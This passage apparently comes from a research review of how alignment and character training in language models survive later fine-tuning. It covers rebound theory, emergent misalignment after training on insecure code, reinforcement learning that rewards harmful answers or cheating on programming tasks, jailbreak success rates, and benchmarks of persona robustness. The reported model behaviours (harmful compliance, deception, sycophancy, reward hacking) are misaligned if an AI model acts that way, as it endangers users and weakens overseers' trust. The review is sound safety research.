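Here |D₁| and |D₂| are the sizes of the pretraining and alignment datasets, and each Δ is the change in KL divergence between the model and that dataset. The same rule describes two springs joined end to end, where a force stretches the weaker spring further. The smaller dataset acts as the weaker spring.

Suppose a model is trained on 5 trillion tokens of pretraining text and 5 billion tokens of alignment data, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. If fine-tuning moves the model 0.0002 away from the pretraining data, the relation implies that it moves about 0.2 away from the alignment data, ignoring a constant factor. The model would lose much of its alignment, while its general language ability would hardly change.

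The theorem makes the strong assumption that the probabilities of different texts follow the same heavy-tailed distribution in every dataset, which Ji and colleagues call their main theoretical limitation. They also seem to have made a sign error. They subtract the compression rate from a constant, which makes higher values better, but then interpret a rise as damage. The theorem is therefore better evidence for the relative size of the two changes than for their direction.

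The theorem also treats all the data as one mixture, so it doesn't account for the order of training, which matters a great deal in practice. In the shipping-world experiment by Baines and colleagues, fewer than 100,000 tokens of conflicting examples, which came last in training, overrode the earlier documents. Even large changes in the number of earlier documents affected the model's choices less than the mix of fine-tuning examples did.

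A bigger problem is that the theorem compares two datasets in one model, whereas rebound is a claim about two models with different amounts of alignment training. In the spring analogy, a larger alignment set would be a stiffer spring and stretch less under the same force. The formulas in the proof don't predict a faster fall either, because when the pretraining set is very large, the change per added example depends on the size of that set and hardly at all on the size of the alignment set. The case for rebound therefore depends on the experiments.

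### The rebound experiment

To test resistance to fine-tuning, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints during supervised fine-tuning. They trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones, and later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). The lower loss could also mean that the earlier checkpoints' answers were easier to predict.

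The rebound experiment used two tasks. In one, models continued film reviews from their first few words, and the score was the share of continuations that a classifier rated positive. In the other, models answered questions from a safety dataset, and another model rated how safe the answers were. Ji and colleagues first trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive examples (favourable reviews or safe answers), then trained each resulting model on 100 to 2,000 negative examples.

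Models given more positive training started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The scores fell steeply at first and then levelled off. Ji and colleagues attribute the steep fall to rebound, because the model is still far from its pretrained behaviour, and the levelling off to resistance, because the model has by then nearly returned to that behaviour.

Falling faster and ending lower have different implications, as these invented scores show:

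| Positive training | Score before negative training | Score after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| 10,000 examples, faster fall only | 90 | 40 | 50 |
| 10,000 examples, faster fall and lower end | 90 | 30 | 60 |

In the second row, the extra training neither helped nor harmed the model, which declined faster only because it started higher. In the third row, the extra training left the model worse off, which is the pattern Ji and colleagues report.

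A return to pretraining doesn't explain the third row very well. Two copies of a model that are both returning to the same starting point should meet there, not cross on the way. The 10,000 favourable reviews may also have taught the model how to write film reviews, which made unfavourable ones easier to learn. Ji and colleagues again found rebound when they repeated the film-review experiment with negative training first and positive training second, but that result fits either explanation.

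The effect grew with model size across Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. Larger models' performance fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. The same pattern appeared with more pretraining, in checkpoints of the small model TinyLlama taken between 2 and 3 trillion tokens. The effect remained on film reviews when the second round of training used DPO, and it also appeared in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

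These results come from old models and two narrow tasks. The extra examples were all of one kind, and the later training taught the exact opposite. Even the largest positive set was tiny compared with the more than two million SFT examples used to train a model like Olmo 3. The experiment shows that more of the same narrow training can be easy to reverse, but it doesn't test more varied post-training.

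It also doesn't cover pressure within a conversation. The survey experiment by Liu and colleagues showed that a model that is hard to talk out of a position can still be easy to train out of it.

### More safety training that lasted longer

*LoX* (2025) reports the opposite trend in models that were given different amounts of safety training and then fine-tuned. After fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 33% of the time when the safety training had used 22,500 examples and 15% of the time when it had used 65,600.

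The type of later training may explain the disagreement. *LoX* measured how much less safe models became after fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics, which doesn't directly contradict a refusal. Ji and colleagues trained on the reverse of what the model had learned. The datasets also differed in size, with even the smallest safety set in *LoX* more than twice as large as the largest positive set in the rebound experiment.

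The content of safety training matters as well as the amount. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) compared safety datasets that were similar to the later fine-tuning data, unlike it, or chosen at random, and found that this similarity affected how long the safety training lasted. A developer who doesn't know how customers will fine-tune a model therefore can't easily predict how well its refusals will hold up.

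OpenAI's work on beneficial traits provides the most striking evidence against rebound. Jagadeesh and colleagues took versions of a model from before and after reinforcement learning, 5% of which rewarded beneficial traits, and fine-tuned both to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far each version's scores fell, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Test | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall after reinforcement learning with trait data |
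|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both versions learned to give worse medical advice, but the damage spread beyond medical advice much less in the version with more post-training. That version probably also started with higher scores, which would mean its scores fell less despite having more room to fall.

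The comparison can't show whether the trait data or the additional training caused the difference. Jagadeesh and colleagues used a compute-matched control in their other experiments but not in this one, and they acknowledge that a large amount of reinforcement learning might entrench aligned behaviour regardless of what the training contains. Running the same test on the control model would help settle the question.

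### Emergent misalignment

The spread of damage from medical advice to unrelated questions is an example of emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025 in models trained on insecure code, the case that the persona selection account tries to explain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines it more strictly. The bad behaviour must increase because of the fine-tuning, appear on prompts outside the fine-tuning subject, involve content from outside that subject, and not result from the model becoming less capable.

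If rebound were general, heavily post-trained models should be especially prone to losing their earlier training when fine-tuned again. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a result that looks like this. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and had each complete 240 sentences, such as one about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. Alignment scores dropped more in models that had scored higher beforehand (r = −0.60).

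But fine-tuning on secure code also lowered some models' scores. When Schreiber and Goldstein compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, the link with initial alignment almost disappeared (r = −0.15). Better-aligned models may lose more from any fine-tuning, perhaps partly because their scores start higher, and may not be more prone to emergent misalignment in particular.

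Three of the model families in the study include both a base model and a post-trained version. For each of two runs, the table shows how much lower the copy trained on insecure code scored on a ten-point alignment scale than the copy trained on secure code. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Family | Base model | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 671B | 1.34, 2.29* | 3.06*, 4.42* |
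| Qwen3, 30B | 0.34, 1.00* | 0.29, 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.07 (one run) | 0.22, 0.18 |

Emergent misalignment was stronger with post-training than without it in DeepSeek and weaker in Qwen, while Llama showed no clear effect in either version. These results only compare some post-training with none. None of these emergent misalignment studies varies the amount of post-training in one model while keeping its content the same, so they can't show whether more post-training makes a model more or less susceptible.

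Model size predicts emergent misalignment less reliably than it first appeared to. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between the two, driven by models above 200 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models on 13 fine-tuning datasets and found no clear relationship. The two newest models were the least susceptible, but newer models differ from older ones in many ways besides the amount of post-training. The two studies also measured different things. Domingues and colleagues scored eight behaviours separately, including deception and sycophancy, and found that models with the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways.

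A small experiment comes closer to testing whether well-learned behaviour is more fragile. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained a GPT-2-sized model from scratch on artificial tasks, each with two valid answers. They called one answer aligned and the other misaligned, taught the model the aligned answers, and then retrained it on the misaligned answer to one task in one subject area. The more accurately the model had learned a task, the more the misaligned answer spread to other subject areas. However, there were only six tasks, and they differed in difficulty, so the model may simply generalise better on easier tasks, whichever answer it learns.

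Emergent misalignment doesn't seem to be a simple return to the pretrained model's behavior. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026; a different Zhang from the study of harmful openings) compared narrowly fine-tuned models with their pretrained versions, question by question. If fine-tuning had only stripped away the post-training, both should do badly on largely the same questions. On the two larger question sets, the average correlation between their harmlessness scores was about 0.30, so the pretrained model's score accounted for only about 9% of the variation in the fine-tuned model's score.

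The misalignment is also easy to reverse. In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), about 35 steps of training on secure code realigned a model on the main test, though recovery on some other measures took much longer. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned misaligned chat models on good answers to one type of request in one subject. For most combinations of request type and subject, this brought the misalignment close to zero. Elasticity would predict easy reversal only if the good behaviour were closer to pretraining than the misaligned behaviour was. A simpler explanation is that any recent, narrow fine-tuning is easy to undo.

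### Rewards that oppose a character

Later reinforcement learning can also reward a model for breaking the rules that character training taught it. Khursheed and colleagues tested this on the gpt-oss-20b models they had trained on a five-rule constitution. One experiment rewarded models for answering harmful requests written in a particular format and penalised them for answering other harmful requests. After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests in that format, and the character-trained models to 60%. After 120 steps, the rates were almost the same.

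Character training therefore delayed the change but didn't prevent it. The rule against causing harm doesn't seem to explain the delay, because a model trained on the constitution without that rule changed about as slowly. Rewarding the models for following the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the change further, but the rate still reached 65%.

The character-trained models also retained their rules. Their reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. The training seems to have made them interpret the rules more narrowly.

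More of the character survived where the new reward didn't directly oppose it. In another experiment, the models learned to cheat on programming tasks, but the character-trained models still cheated only about half as often as the original on a separate set of text tasks. Their preference for American companies often faded under later reinforcement learning, even when the reward didn't oppose it, while their preference for certain cheeses mostly lasted. Both preferences came from the same training process, so the amount of training is unlikely to explain why one lasted better.

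### Keeping safety through further training

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the data is harmless. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instruction examples was enough to disrupt refusals. Choosing the 100 examples that conflicted least with the safety training helped somewhat, but attacks still succeeded more than 52% of the time.

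*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of safety training during later fine-tuning as catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. It adapts methods from continual learning, the study of how to train on a series of tasks without such losses. One such method is replaying a 5% share of safety examples, which restored refusals after chemistry training in the persona experiment. Constraining the first few tokens of each answer is another way to protect refusals.

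In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead leave out the examples that do the most damage. They calculate each example's gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change it would make to the weights, and train on the 20% of examples whose gradients are closest to the median size. The table shows attack success rates after training on 3,000 examples from the same harmless dataset.

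| Examples used | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Middle-sized gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |

Every model in the table was trained on harmless data, and each model's three fine-tuned versions were trained on the same number of examples. Many of the damaging examples called for a very short answer, such as a category label, from a model that usually wrote full replies. Limiting the size of each gradient wasn't enough to solve the problem. The smallest gradients preserved safety best, but the model learned slightly less of the new task with them.

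Bach and colleagues connect their results to elasticity. Models trained on examples with the largest gradients ended up closer to the pretrained model than those trained on examples with middle-sized gradients, with a KL divergence of 0.14 against 0.18 in Qwen and 0.51 against 0.68 in Llama. This supports the idea that some fine-tuning moves a model back towards its pretrained state. But the size of the effect depended on which examples the model trained on, and the experiment didn't vary how much alignment training the model had already received.

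Stopping fine-tuning early can also help. In five of the seven runs where insecure code caused emergent misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein found a checkpoint with at least 90% of the new skill and no statistically significant misalignment, though small effects could have gone unnoticed. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide intermediate checkpoints for GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein cut the learning rate to 3% of the default instead. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly 98% of the skill. When the training data was reckless medical advice, however, no aligned checkpoint had 90% of the skill, because the skill itself was a willingness to put people at risk.

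## Differences between released model families

Most people choosing a language model can't retrain it to see how firm its values are, so they have to compare released models. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, found that Anthropic's Claude models were about 30 times as robust as models from DeepSeek, xAI and Meta. They attribute the gap mainly to post-training. But their measure of robustness is narrower than the word suggests, and the case that post-training caused the gap is fairly weak.

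### Fifteen models in a hundred roles

Costa and colleagues used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which psychologists designed to measure how much people care about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents answer 30 scored questions on a scale from 0 to 5, such as how strongly they agree that all children need to learn respect for authority.

The researchers tested 15 models. In each request, they told a model to play one of 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and asked it one question. They repeated every combination of character and question ten times, for a total of 30,000 requests per model. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to a very low 0.1.

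If σ(p, q) is the standard deviation of the ten ratings that a model gives to question q as character p, then

R = 1 / (average of σ(p, q) over all characters and questions)

Costa and colleagues call R moral robustness. They also calculate moral susceptibility, S, which measures how much the answers change from one character to another. For each question, they average each character's ten ratings and take the standard deviation of the 100 averages. S is the mean of those standard deviations over the 30 questions.

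Suppose a model always rates a question 3 when playing a tour guide and 5 when playing a soldier. Each character's answer never varies, so this question doesn't lower R, but the difference between the characters raises S.

| Model | R | Average spread (1/R) | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.009 | 0.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.0 | 0.011 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.7 | 0.036 | 0.81 |
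| GPT-4.1 | 14.5 | 0.069 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.9 | 0.078 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 12.3 | 0.081 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 11.3 | 0.088 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.100 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 9.8 | 0.103 | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.6 | 0.218 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.4 | 0.229 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.1 | 0.245 | 0.79 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 3.3 | 0.300 | 0.92 |
| Grok 4 | 3.3 | 0.302 | 0.77 |
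| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.306 | 0.70 |

A model's family accounts for 96% of the variance in the logarithm of R, compared with about 36% on average when the 15 models are sorted at random into six groups of the same sizes. Without the two Claude models, the same calculation on the published values still gives 89%. Model size had no consistent effect, and the smaller of the two Gemini models was nearly three times as robust as the larger one.

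Susceptibility varied much less. The most susceptible model scored 1.6 times as high as the least susceptible, and model family accounted for 54% of the variance. Grouping the models at random would produce a family pattern that strong about one time in seven.

### What a 33-fold gap amounts to

The average spreads are easier to interpret than R. When nine of ten ratings are the same and the tenth is one point away, the standard deviation is about 0.32. DeepSeek V3's average of 0.31 is what we would see if this happened for nearly every combination of character and question. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average is what we would see if it happened for only about 3% of combinations. Claude's ratings are clearly more repeatable, but DeepSeek V3's usually stay close together too.

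The low temperature also magnifies small differences between models. At temperature T, the probability of each rating is proportional to its probability at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/T, which is the tenth power when T is 0.1. The table shows three invented models that split their probability between ratings of 3 and 4 on every question.

| Probabilities at temperature 1 | R at temperature 1 | Probabilities at temperature 0.1 | R at temperature 0.1 |
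|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 2.0 | 88% and 12% | 3.1 |
| 60% and 40% | 2.0 | 98% and 2% | 7.7 |
| 70% and 30% | 2.2 | 99.98% and 0.02% | 69 |

These models are almost equally repeatable at a temperature of 1, but at 0.1, R differs between them by a factor of 22. Costa and colleagues saw the same widening at lower temperatures in five OpenAI models whose probabilities they could read directly, although the ranking of those models stayed the same over the range tested.

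R therefore depends heavily on how much a model prefers its favourite rating to the next one. The only pressure in the experiment is the instruction to be someone else, and S, rather than R, measures the response to it. Nobody argues with the model, attempts a jailbreak or holds a long conversation with it. Both Claude models are in the middle of the table on S.

### Does post-training explain the gap?

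Costa and colleagues conclude that companies' post-training probably determines R, because R differs sharply between companies but not with model size. They attribute S to pretraining, because S differs little between companies and all of them pretrain on much the same kinds of text. They suggest that Claude's high scores may come from Anthropic's "constitutional AI" method, in which a model critiques its own answers against written principles. This may give the model a clearer idea of how different characters would judge a question.

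But models from one company may share pretraining data, architecture and the software that runs them, as well as post-training. The benchmark included no base models, and nobody measured how much post-training any of the 15 models received. A company whose models score highly could have done more post-training than its competitors, different post-training, or neither.

In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) tested 21 models from six families. They had each model chat about a topic such as grammar or chess, then gave it a questionnaire on ten personal values, such as tradition and benevolence. They measured a model's stability as the correlation between how it ranked the values after one topic and how it ranked them after another.

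Every tuned model was more stable than its base model when it wasn't playing a character. In the largest Llama 2 model, for instance, the correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.47. This suggests that post-training helps. But Qwen 72B, a base model, reached 0.73, higher than any tuned model outside the Mixtral family. Differences that arise before post-training can evidently be larger than the effect of post-training. Kovač and colleagues suspect that the amount of pretraining data matters, though the Qwen models with more data were also larger.

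The effect of post-training also seems too small to explain a 33-fold gap by itself. Han and colleagues found that post-training reduced the average spread on personality questions by roughly 40%. The same reduction on the moral questionnaire would raise R by a factor of about 1.7. This comparison is rough because their questions and sampling settings were different, and Claude's post-training may be unusually effective.

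*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026), a follow-up by two of the same researchers, tests whether further training changes R. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models on either secure or insecure code. R fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after secure code. In a separate experiment with two Qwen models, even training on good medical advice lowered R by 26%.

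These results support part of the original argument, because training after pretraining can change R a great deal. But the additional training lowered R, even when the data was harmless. A lower R didn't always mean worse behaviour. After training on secure code, GPT-4o's R on a personality questionnaire fell by 57%, while its alignment score rose slightly, from 93.2 to 95.7 out of 100.

R also doesn't show whether a model's instability comes from small or large changes in its answers. About two-thirds of the unstable answers varied by a single point after training on secure code, while larger jumps were more common after training on insecure code. After insecure code, GPT-4o's ratings differed by at least four points on the five-point range for 109 of 3,000 combinations of character and question, compared with two after secure code.

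### Rankings that depend on the test

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026) presents PERSIST, a set of tests for stability that changes the prompt rather than repeating it. Tosato and colleagues gave personality questionnaires to 25 open models with between 1 billion and 685 billion parameters. In the main test, they asked the questions in 250 different orders, with each question following the earlier ones in the same conversation.

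The test used a temperature of 0, so in principle a model would always give the same answer to an identical prompt, and every model's R would be infinite. But changing the order of the questions was enough to change the models' answers. The standard deviation was above 0.3 on a five-point scale even in models with more than 400 billion parameters.

Tosato and colleagues describe the benefit of size as limited. Larger models gave significantly steadier answers, but their average scores were also more extreme. Scores near the end of a scale have less room to vary, so some of the improvement may not reflect more stable traits.

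Letting a model reason before it answered usually made its answers less consistent, including for the Claude models, which the researchers added for this part of the study. Different runs produced different lines of reasoning, which led to different ratings. Grok 4, near the bottom of the table for R, is a reasoning model, so its low score could be partly due to reasoning before it answers.

A comparison of newer models gives a very different ranking. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens of an imaginary currency and a certain payment of 5 to 15 tokens. They presented each choice 50 times and estimated the certain payment at which each model stopped preferring the gamble.

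| Model | Standard deviation of the switching point | Shift when payments appear separately instead of together |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 1.459 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 |

Mikaelson and colleagues describe Opus 5 as more stable than the other models, but both columns measure variation, so their figures show that it was the least stable. Claude was the most repeatable family on the moral questionnaire but is the least stable here, while Grok looks very steady. The two results don't contradict each other, because this study tested newer models on a different task, but they make it hard to call one company's models more stable in general.

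The other three models probably calculated the gamble's average value, which is 10 tokens, and a model that does this will give the same answer however the question is worded. Opus 5 also took the recipient into account, switching at 7.98 tokens when the payoff went to a person, 9.10 when it went to the model itself and 9.48 when it went to another AI. GPT-5.6 Sol switched at 9.50 in all three cases. Many users might prefer Opus 5 because it was more careful with a person's payoff.

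Results from more realistic scenarios support this explanation. Models also gave consistent answers when a bad outcome would trigger a fixed consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, even though those answers didn't maximise the expected payoff. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively suggest that a model is stable when the situation lets it settle on one clear rule, whatever the rule is. When the prompt left open whether to maximise a number or show restraint, small changes in wording affected the answers more.

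Claude Sonnet 4.5 may also have given a fixed, cautious response to the moral questionnaire when it had no character to play. It averaged exactly 2.0 on harm, loyalty and authority, with no reported error, while every other model averaged at least 3.5 on harm. Such a response would be extremely repeatable, but it would be weak evidence of how firmly Claude cares about harm. This doesn't explain Claude's score in the main test, where its answers varied with the character.

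A model can also answer one problem consistently without applying the same policy to similar problems. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral about risk when a gamble was worth $10 on average, but it would give up about 8% of the average value for certainty when the gamble was worth $10 million.

Other comparisons rank the models differently again. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) tested repeated summaries of customer comments and found that the themes changed least between runs with Claude Fable 5, which scored 0.616 on a measure where lower is steadier. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.706 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.877. *ContextEcho* compared 23 models and found that the company that made a model was a poor predictor of how much its manner changed in a long coding session.

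Models also change between generations. The OpenAI models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested generally became steadier from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that later and larger Qwen models express a narrower range of values than earlier, smaller ones. Neither trend isolates the effect of post-training from the effects of changes in size and pretraining, but both suggest that a 2025 ranking may not hold for a company's current models.

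### Taking on a character

*Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing models under pressure. It measures separately how deeply a model adopts a character and how far its behaviour then moves towards harm. It uses 30 test prompts, including one that tells the model to step out of any character and say who it really is. GPT-4.1 judged the answers, and the results range from 0 to 1.

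Berczi and colleagues measured how deeply models adopted the characters of Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader and Marie Curie. When a short system prompt assigned Voldemort, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.96 for depth of adoption and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.35. Haiku rarely refused the questions about its identity and mostly kept answering as the assistant. Berczi and colleagues think Anthropic's character and safety training is a likely reason, but they didn't vary that training.

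Adopting a character didn't always change a model's behaviour. After reading 32 examples in its prompt, GPT-4.1 called itself Voldemort but refused to explain how a leader could silence critical journalists. It gave advice when a system prompt assigned it the same character. A model could also play Marie Curie deeply without drifting, as expected, since the measure counts only movement towards harm. The researchers found no large drift without deep adoption, so a model that resists a villain's identity may also be less likely to act like one.

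Two models, GPT-4.1 and Haiku, completed both this test and the moral questionnaire. On one measure of whether the model identified as Voldemort, GPT-4.1 scored 0.95 and Haiku 0.43. But their susceptibility scores on the questionnaire were 0.82 and 0.75, so Haiku's moral ratings changed with the character almost as much as GPT-4.1's did. Haiku seems to estimate how a character such as a tour guide would answer without identifying as that character.

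*Personascope* is a preliminary method. Most results come from only eight samples per prompt, and question wording had a large effect. In one test, a model fine-tuned as Voldemort scored 0.80 on a leading question and zero on an open one.

Experiments with up to 15 models from six companies tested which identities models prefer. Models usually preferred to keep any coherent description of themselves that their system prompt supplied, but their preference for keeping a bare statement that they were an AI assistant was much weaker. Older models such as GPT-4 had weak preferences between identities, while newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 had stronger preferences. Grok 4.1 Fast's preference for keeping whatever identity it received was among the strongest, although the Grok 4 models gave some of the least repeatable moral ratings.

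Models from different companies also have fairly similar default characters. *Same Voice, Different Lab* (Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo, 2026) applied the forced-choice test from *Open Character Training* to nine models, using 144 traits. The average correlation between two models' trait rankings was 0.76. All nine favoured traits such as structured and methodical, and they differed mostly in style, such as how poetic or playful they were.

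The correlation between the rankings of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 was 0.91, higher than the 0.83 between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o. A model's family therefore doesn't reliably predict even its character. The test used single-turn conversations, so two models with nearly identical rankings could still differ greatly in how well they keep to them.

### How much varies within one recipe

Even if two companies used exactly the same training recipe, their models would differ by chance. Jailbreak tests by Chang and colleagues on pairs of identically trained models show how much. The 75 base models came from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets. For each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, the researchers compared how often the 150 safety-trained copies failed to refuse.

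| What the two models have in common, besides safety training | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Which jailbreaks worked depended much more on the particular pretraining run than on the data. Repeating a run with the same random seed raised the correlation between runs only to 0.844, probably because tiny differences in the hardware's calculations build up during training.

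The dataset accounted for 49% of the variation between models in average failure rate, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the post-training examples for 19%. When Chang and colleagues compared two datasets using one model from each, the result disagreed with a comparison of the six-model averages 23.4% of the time. Estimating a dataset's average failure rate from one model gave a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, and using three pretraining runs reduced that to 2.0 points.

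If two companies' models differ by a few points in attack success rate, the difference could easily come from chance in pretraining. Outsiders can't measure this variation because companies normally release only one model trained in a given way. Chang and colleagues tested models with at most 1 billion parameters, and nobody knows whether the variation is as large in commercial models.

This kind of chance is a less convincing explanation for the gap in R, because the two Claude models have similar scores and all five GPT models score between 9.8 and 14.5. But models from the same company aren't independent. DeepSeek V3.1, for example, builds on the same base model as V3. The benchmark therefore has closer to six data points than 15 for a claim about how companies train their models.

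Results for a released model can also change over time. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) measured how much an elite education increased the amount models chose to invest, then repeated the test five weeks later. The effect fell from 0.34 to 0.17 standard deviations in GPT-5.6 Sol and rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in Claude Fable 5.1. The 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap for either model, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the changes. Anyone comparing two commercial models should test them at the same time and record the date.

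## Models trained for benchmarks or on another model's answers

Outsiders who don't know how a company trained a model often suspect that it was in a hurry, trained mainly on tasks that resemble benchmarks or on a stronger assistant's answers, and spent little effort on character. Such a model would have the manner of an assistant but weakly held values, so small cues, such as a different name in the system prompt, should change its behaviour a lot.

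This hypothesis requires evidence that a particular model had this kind of training, and separate evidence that such training weakens values.

### Signs of training for the test

A model can score well on a benchmark because it is capable or because it has practised that kind of question. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, separated the two by letting every model practise before the test. They first trained each model with reinforcement learning on one question with a known answer, which taught it the format. They then had it answer the other questions repeatedly and rewarded it for matching its own most common answer, so the training used no other correct answers.

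Before this practice, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned for reasoning beat their base model by an average of 27 percentage points on mathematics. Afterwards, the gap almost vanished. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's answers and kept its lead. Distillation therefore seems to have taught it more than familiarity with the test.

A gap that shrinks in this way is evidence of familiarity, but it doesn't show that anyone targeted the benchmark. Any fine-tuning on mathematics would give a model some practice at mathematics questions. The experiment also didn't measure values.

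Poor performance on new versions of a familiar task is another sign of overfitting. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) cites IF-Bench, which tests whether models can follow 58 kinds of instruction outside the usual set. Models tended to overfit to the usual kinds, although reinforcement learning on checkable tasks also improved their performance on new ones.

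A third approach compares scores on public tests with scores on private ones that developers can't train on. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The table shows scores from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on two coding tests: the public SWE-Bench Verified and the private PortBench, in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language.

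| Model | SWE-Bench Verified | PortBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6 | 80.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6 | 43.8 |

GLM-5.2 was about 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 points behind on the private one. Z.ai had placed its coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

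Benchmark targeting would produce this pattern, but so would a real difference between the two kinds of work. Claude Opus 4.8 shows the pattern too, scoring 6 points above GPT-5.5 on the public test and 17 points below it on the private one. If the pattern proves that Z.ai trained for the benchmark, it should also count against Anthropic. The safer conclusion is that the public test overstates how close some models are, whichever country they come from.

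### Rewards for correct answers

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is the kind of training most closely tied to benchmark scores. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, argue that it should leave safety alone if correct answers and safe answers are unrelated. They treat a model as choosing among possible paths to an answer. As with preference data, ideal training under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the probability of each path r by a weight

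w(r) = exp(g(r)/β)

where g(r) is the chance that the path leads to a correct answer. If s(r) is the chance that the path is safe, then

change in safety = Cov(s, w) / average of w

with the covariance and the average taken over the original model's paths.

Suppose a model uses two paths equally often, and training then gives the more accurate one three times the weight of the other, so the model uses it 75% of the time. If both paths are safe 90% of the time, the model's overall safety rate stays at 90%. But if the more accurate path is safe 80% of the time and the other is always safe, the overall rate falls from 90% to 85%.

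The theory analyses each prompt separately, but real training changes weights that the model uses for every prompt. Training on mathematics questions can therefore affect how the model answers a harmful request.

Cho and colleagues also tested Qwen models on five sets of harmful requests. On average, the share of harmful answers was 3 percentage points lower after reinforcement learning on mathematics or code. In two models trained instead by SFT on written reasoning, it was 25 points higher. The table shows this share for the largest set, which has 1,000 requests.

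| Starting model | Before | After reinforcement learning | After SFT on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | 62.6% | 38.0%, 52.6% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 26.1% | 28.2% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 14.3% | 14.9%, 17.1% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-tuned | 9.9% | 15.7% | 27.5%, 50.3% |

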